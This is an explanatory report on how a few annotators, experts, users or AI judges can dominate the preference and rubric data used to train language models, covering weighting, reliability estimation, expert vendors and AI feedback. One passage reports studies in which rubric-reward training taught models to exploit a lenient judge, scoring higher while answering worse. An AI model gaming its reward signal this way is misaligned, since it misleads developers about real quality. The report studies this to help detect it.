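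The weights also give more influence to mistakes by occasional annotators. At a ρ of 0.05, one careless label from someone with ten labels counts as much as 35 from someone with 1,000. Suppose that ten people supply 1,000 labels each and 1,000 people supply ten each. The occasional annotators supply half the labels but have 97% of the total weight. If 22% of them guess throughout, about the rate at which Mechanical Turk's best-rated workers failed attention checks, weighting raises the share of guesses in the training signal from 11% to 21%. If everyone had to complete at least 100 comparisons, the most heavily weighted label would count about nine times as much as the least, down from 35 times.

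Using the wrong ρ also loses information. If people in this example don't differ on a question, the weights make the 20,000 labels only as informative as about 10,600. Since ρ varies from one trait to another, no single set of weights will suit every trait. Weights and caps also apply to accounts, so someone with several accounts can get around both.

### Estimating who is reliable

The formula above assumes that everyone is equally careful. Other methods estimate each person's reliability from the labels. Many build on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the true answers and each observer's reliability together, as Huang and colleagues did for MultiPref. Crowd-BT, from 2013, brought a similar idea to comparisons by extending the Bradley-Terry model:

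P(A beats B) = β × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − β) × sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

Here β is a worker's competence. A worker with β = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with β = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with β = 0 tends to choose the worse answer.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a simpler form, sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where r is an answer's score and β is the worker's competence, between −1 and 1. If two answers differ in score by 0.8, a fully competent worker (β = 1) chooses the better one 69% of the time, compared with 60% for a worker with β = 0.5 and 31% for one with β = −1. Their method estimates each worker's competence together with the scores and doesn't need test questions with known answers.

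The new method made little difference on clean data. In one dataset, 4,091 workers had made 250,249 judgements of which of two people in photographs was older, and the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy questions. The new method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the plain model's performance fell substantially and the new method's fell much less. In simulations that spread the same number of comparisons over more workers, down to about three comparisons per worker, every method did worse.

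These results may not carry over to preference data. Age has a right answer, and each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons, so the methods had plenty of evidence about each one. Most responses in preference data appear only once or a few times. Shejole and colleagues leave using their approach to train language models for future work.

Huang and colleagues did apply reliability estimates to language models. After estimating the true preference behind each comparison, they drop those that they class as ties, 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2. They then weight the votes on each remaining comparison by the voters' reliability, leaving out votes for a tie, and calculate a consistency score s. It is 1 if all the votes favour the same answer and 0 if the weighted votes are evenly split. The comparison's weight in training is

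½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 1 and equally reliable voters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50. Contested comparisons therefore still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

They used these weights in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and in two related methods. On MultiPref, adding their approach to DPO raised a Llama 3 model's win rate against a GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3% on a benchmark that corrects for answer length. Across two language models, two datasets and three training methods, the approach improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly.

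Most of the improvement came from the first step, estimating the true preferences and dropping ties, which raised the win rate to 37.5% in the Llama 3 test without the consistency weights. The approach also helped on HelpSteer2, which has no annotator codes, so the improvement can't come entirely from knowing which annotators are reliable. The approach needs several labels for every comparison, and MultiPref's four labels cost four times as much as one. Language models judged the benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people outside the pool would prefer the answers.

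### How reliability weights can increase concentration

These methods have no separate record of the truth, so they infer it from the labels, most of which come from prolific annotators. Suppose three people judge each pair of equally good answers. Two belong to a small prolific group that chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, and the third is an occasional annotator who chooses it 40% of the time. If the majority vote counts as the truth, the prolific annotators are scored as right 84% of the time and the occasional ones 60%. Weighting votes by these rates raises the share of the vote for longer answers from 66.7% to 69.5%, which moves the data further towards the prolific group's preference.

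A competence score that can go below zero may do more harm. If most labels favour long answers, someone who consistently prefers short ones may receive a negative score (β). The method of Shejole and colleagues would then count each of their choices as evidence for the other answer, because it can't distinguish a worker with a minority taste from a hostile one.

Reliability weighting can also give occasional annotators less weight simply because their reliability estimates are unstable, as they were in MultiPref. It can therefore work against the formula based on the number of labels, which gives more weight to each label from an occasional annotator. Developers can reduce the instability by pulling uncertain estimates towards the pool average. They can reduce the bias towards the majority by repeating comparisons and measuring how consistent each annotator is with their own earlier answers.

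Annotators' identities also make it possible to compare how strongly the same person feels about different choices. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, but some people choose quickly even when their preference is weak. *ResponseRank* therefore ranks each person's choices only against that person's other choices, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the stronger preferences. In simulations in which some annotators were faster than others, the method matched the performance of an ordinary reward model using 61–83% as much data.

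On MultiPref, ranking by response time within each annotator did poorly. Ranking by stated preference strength raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which could be chance. The method's best result, a gain of 3 points, came from using agreement among the four people who judged each pair, which doesn't require knowing who they were. Ranking within each annotator also doesn't reduce a prolific person's influence, because all of that person's choices still count in training.

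### What a dataset could publish

Many of these corrections need annotator codes, which few preference datasets include. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that records of how tasks reached people are often missing too. A developer could keep the codes, these records and its comparisons private and still publish the number of labels from each annotator, sorted by size and without names. Anyone could then calculate every top-k share and the exact effective number of annotators. Guittet and colleagues call for medical trials to publish cluster sizes for a similar reason. The developer could round the counts if necessary and give separate lists for writing prompts, for judging answers and for each main type of prompt.

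To show whether annotators differ, a developer could also report an estimate of ρ for a few traits, such as choosing the longer answer, along with the agreement rate on overlapping items and the accuracy on unseen annotators. None of these figures would identify anyone in a large pool.

Publishing label counts needs more care when the pool of workers is small. *Consent in Crisis* reports that eight of its 14 workers were in Pakistan, two in Bangladesh and one in each of four other countries. Adding label counts by country would reveal exactly how much work each of those four workers did, and roughly what they earned. Combining the smallest groups would avoid this.

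Releasing a worker code with each label allows much more research but carries more risk of identifying workers. The dataset behind *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), which came from a commercial crowdsourcing platform, has anonymised worker codes but omits the task content to protect clients' rights. Researchers can use it to study agreement, but not to train a reward model, which needs the text. If annotators wrote any of that text, their style may identify them. Geva and colleagues' model recognised prolific question writers from their questions alone. A new random code for each dataset would at least stop outsiders from looking up a worker's marketplace account. Releasing exact times would reveal when people work, but the week and the order of each person's labels would usually be enough to check whether their preferences drift.

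## Does replacing crowdworkers with experts, users or AI judges remove the problem?

Caps, weights and held-out tests are all meant for a developer who pays a pool of annotators to compare answers. Instead, developers are increasingly buying longer pieces of work from professionals, collecting choices from their products' users, and having language models do much of the judging. Only collecting users' choices clearly increases the number of people whose judgement counts, but users are also the hardest to check. With experts and AI judges, a model's rewards can depend on fewer people than before.

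### From Mechanical Turk to expert vendors

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). In late August it announced that the marketplace would shut on September 30, giving workers about five weeks' notice. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers are also no longer available through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services for sending data to human reviewers.

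Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Demand for labelled data has grown, as The Next Web points out, but buyers now pay for selected workforces and expert annotation.

The closure removed a source of concentration, because a small minority of workers did most of the tasks on the site. But developers also lost an easy way to spread work out, since they had been able to post a batch there with a low limit on tasks per person and reach hundreds of workers.

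Mercor, one of the largest expert vendors, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts, so fewer than 1% of them work on a given day. He also counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone. If the 30,000 were spread evenly across those occupations, each would have about 38 people, divided among Mercor's clients.

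Individual projects can still be large. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, says that hundreds of people work on her Mercor project and 40 on her own team, which writes prompts about fictional cases. She works about 20 hours a week, and a doctor in the same article works about ten.

Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Foody writes that AI labs and other companies draw on the same expert network, so the same people may produce training data for competing models. Any habit these people share could then appear in several models, and a lab would not notice it by comparing its model with a competitor's.

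### What a rubric's author controls

Much of the new work consists of writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring the answers to a prompt. A Chinese feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer under the name Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. AI companies want rubrics for work such as advertising copy, which a computer cannot test the way it can check whether code runs.

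Each criterion carries a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. In one simple version,

reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive weights

with anything below zero counted as zero. Take the coffee stain on the wool jumper again. Suppose an expert gives 8 points for advice to blot the stain, 5 for advice to use cool water and 3 for brevity, and takes off 6 for recommending bleach. A short answer that forgets the cool water scores 11/16, or 0.69. A long answer that mentions both steps scores 13/16, or 0.81. If the expert had given brevity 8 points instead of 3, the short answer would have scored 0.76 and the long one 0.62.

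The expert's view of brevity therefore determines which answer wins. In an ordinary preference dataset, other people's comparisons of similar answers would dilute that view, but with a rubric it sets the reward for every answer the model tries on that prompt.

An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) shows how often a developer reuses each rubric. Researchers trained a small model on about 320 prompts, each with a rubric of about seven expert criteria. The model wrote eight answers per prompt in each of five passes through the data, so every rubric scored 40 answers and produced about 300 separate decisions. Over the selected training run, the number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about facts remained unmet.

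Over a whole training run, a rubric author's influence is roughly the share of prompts whose rubrics they wrote. The effective number of annotators can also be calculated for rubric authors, by counting the rubrics each person wrote instead of the labels.

### How many people write them?

Published counts of experts run from six to several hundred. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project that trained AI agents, three experts wrote the rubrics for travel planning and another three wrote those for research and academic writing. The effective number of authors in each field was therefore at most three, and all were in-house colleagues who followed the same handbook.

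For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks, about six each, and 19,356 criteria. They wrote only on topics they knew. If each person kept to one of the 25 topics, there were about seven people per topic. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts in eight fields reviewed 32,274 criteria, an average of about 455 each.

Projects that use experts can cap each person's contribution. *Xpertbench* (2026) allowed each expert to submit at most three prompts and collected more than 1,000, so at least 334 people contributed. But an internal panel then chose which prompts to keep, and its members' tastes could have narrowed the mix again. Larger projects are rare, according to *ProfBench* (2025), because each task takes a long time and people such as physicists with industry experience are hard to recruit.

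Of these projects, only ARISE-RL built training data, and the rest built tests for models. Leading labs do not appear to have published how many people write the rubrics they train on, and press reports give only rough headcounts.

### Do experts agree with one another?

Experts mostly agree when they check a finished rubric. In PRBench, one expert wrote each rubric, a second reviewed it, and an independent expert later marked each criterion as valid or not. The independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria, or all but about one per rubric. But an expert who accepts a criterion might have chosen different criteria or weights if they had written the rubric themselves.

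The best measurement of differences between experts comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met a criterion. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance, about half the intraclass correlation of 0.05 in the earlier examples. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the overall rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

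Even an intraclass correlation this small matters in a large dataset. If all 186 physicians had done the same amount of work, their judgements would have estimated an overall pass rate about as precisely as 6,900 independent judgements.

The 2.4% also reflects only differences in physicians' overall leniency. A doctor who was strict about emergency referrals and lenient about everything else might have an average pass rate and add nothing to that figure. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and almost 82% of the variance came from neither the physician's general leniency nor the criterion. Some of that variance will be individual taste, and some came from the prompts, since missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement.

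The physicians were also applying criteria that were already fixed. Written criteria leave a grader fewer decisions, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and their weights, so most of the room for personal taste is in writing the rubric. Nobody has measured an intraclass correlation for that step in the rubrics that labs use.

### One model behind every score

In training, a language model usually decides which criteria an answer meets. On ordinary answers, using a model instead of experts seems to make little difference. Akyürek and colleagues compared judges on 101 tasks, with agreement scored so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.605, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.589.

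Training then changes the answers to suit the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on rubric rewards from a judge in ByteDance's Doubao family, then had a Doubao model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the results against criteria from physicians. Before training, Doubao counted a criterion as met and DeepSeek counted it as unmet in 27.5% of cases. After training, the figure was 44% to 46%. Scores on the physicians' criteria fell by 8.2 points when Doubao graded the answers and by 28.1 points when DeepSeek did.

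Nobody established which judge was right in each case. But the gap widened only after training, so the trained model had probably learned to write answers that one family of judges accepts too easily. A developer who used only that family would have missed most of the damage.

Using several judges partly solves the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of a reference panel on 2,000 medical and science prompts, and counted how often each judge wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected a criterion.

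### Learning from users

Products such as ChatGPT sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted, whereas a contractor judging somebody else's question has to guess. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and a company can't add test questions or repeat a comparison without interfering with their conversations.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this, in which the two answers come from two different models, one of them known to be better. Attentive users should choose the better model's answers more often, while careless ones will choose each model about half the time. In their model,

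P(user chooses the better model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of people who would prefer the better model's answer after careful thought, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, calculates a likely value for each person, and discards the labels of those who seem careless. Cai and Li report that training on the remaining labels improved the resulting models.

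The method works best on people who vote often. Suppose half of all users are careless and choose at random, while attentive users choose the better model 60% of the time. Someone who picks the better model five times out of five is 71% likely to be attentive, while someone who picks it 60 times out of 100 is 88% likely to be. If the developer keeps only users who are at least 80% likely to be attentive, nobody with fewer than eight votes can pass, so the data comes entirely from frequent voters.

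A lower threshold, such as 50%, causes a different problem. A person who has voted once passes only if they chose the model the developer ranks higher, so among one-time voters the filter keeps only the votes that agree with the developer's ranking.

Like MultiPref's reliability scores, η is low for people with unusual taste, such as a user who consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers. The method also needs a value for μ, which Cai and Li suggest estimating from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, so a handful of people would set the standard for judging everyone else. With 50 such comparisons and a true value of 60%, the estimate could easily fall between 46% and 74%.

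Some users probably vote more than others, just as OpenAssistant's "power users" contributed more than others, but this matters less in a very large pool. If a million people voted as unevenly as the lognormal model fitted to Anthropic's red-team workers suggests, the effective number of annotators would be 1,000,000/e^(σ²), or about 29,000. The larger risk is that voters differ from everyone else. People who use a product often and answer its questions may share tastes, and collecting more votes from them would not correct for this. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour answers that agree with their own prompts, users' votes would also encourage sycophancy.

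### AI feedback

When one model labels everything, the sum of squared shares is 1 and so is the effective number of annotators. Asking the model again reduces its random errors but not its systematic biases. This needn't be as bad as relying on one person, because a model learns from text by many people and its judgements may be closer to average opinion than those of a randomly chosen individual.

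Some evidence suggests that different AI judges share the same leanings. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with three prompts each. They found only small demographic gaps in the models' agreement with human labels, but within each dataset all three models tended to lean towards the same groups. Judgements from three companies' models are therefore not fully independent of one another.

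A single label also can't represent both sides of a contested item, and asking one model to play many people may not restore the missing variety. Brown and colleagues cite research in which models given personas expressed political opinions that varied much less than the real population's.

Models can also share a bias. *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, compared rubrics that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 wrote for 200 training examples. The three sets produced broadly similar scores, but rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter. A developer who checked only whether the models agreed would not have noticed that they were all too lenient.

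### Combining people and models

Skywork-Reward-V2 tests how much human judgement a mostly automatic process needs. Liu and colleagues had people label a set of "gold" comparisons. For each new pair, they retrieved similar gold comparisons and gave them as examples to a group of language models, which chose the better answer. They combined each model's repeated answers, then merged the results across models. The first stage covered about a million pairs, and the second, which produced most of the data, needed no further human labelling.

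In a test of one round, filtering the data with the models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples. The AI judges were from 2025 or earlier, and current models might do better alone.

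The researchers also compared three ways of annotating. When the same people saw only the conversation and the two answers, as most crowdworkers did, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. With written guidance from a language model for each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. With the full procedure, which added search engines and AI assistants, it was 3.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from how people did the work. Because the full procedure included AI help, even the human labels partly reflect a model's advice.

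This arrangement gives the gold annotators unusual influence. Their choices guide the models' labels, and Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on the gold data alone. They used it to filter some of the remaining pairs, keeping only those whose original labels agreed with it. If the gold annotators all preferred long answers, this filter would tend to remove labels from people who preferred short ones.

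### The same four questions for each

| | Independent judges | Consistency | Who is represented | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts writing rubrics | Often one author per prompt, plus reviewers | High when applying fixed criteria, largely unmeasured when choosing them | Professionals who pass a vendor's screening | Every criterion and weight |
| Users | Potentially very many, though fewer after filtering | Hard to measure, especially for occasional voters | People who use the product and choose to vote | Votes for a known better model, but seldom the reasons |
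| AI judges | One per model, or fewer if models share tendencies | High on repeated runs, but training can exploit errors | No identifiable group of people | The prompt, the model version and every label |

A developer can test and correct an AI judge faster than a prolific crowdworker. The developer can show the judge thousands of pairs that differ only in length, measure its preference for long answers, change the instructions and run it again. Doing this with a crowdworker would take weeks, and the worker may have left. Victoria, the contractor Bianet interviewed, described rubrics that kept changing during her project. If a standard changes halfway through, the developer can have an AI judge relabel all the earlier answers, but would have to pay human annotators to do the work again. This works only while the same version of the model remains available.

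Rubrics are also easier to inspect than preference comparisons. If an expert gives brevity 8 points, a colleague can see the number and object to it, while a crowdworker's preference for short answers appears only as a pattern across hundreds of choices. But a rubric usually doesn't show how many others the same person wrote. Vendors may already have much of that information. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. It could therefore probably report how each project's hours were divided among its experts without naming them.
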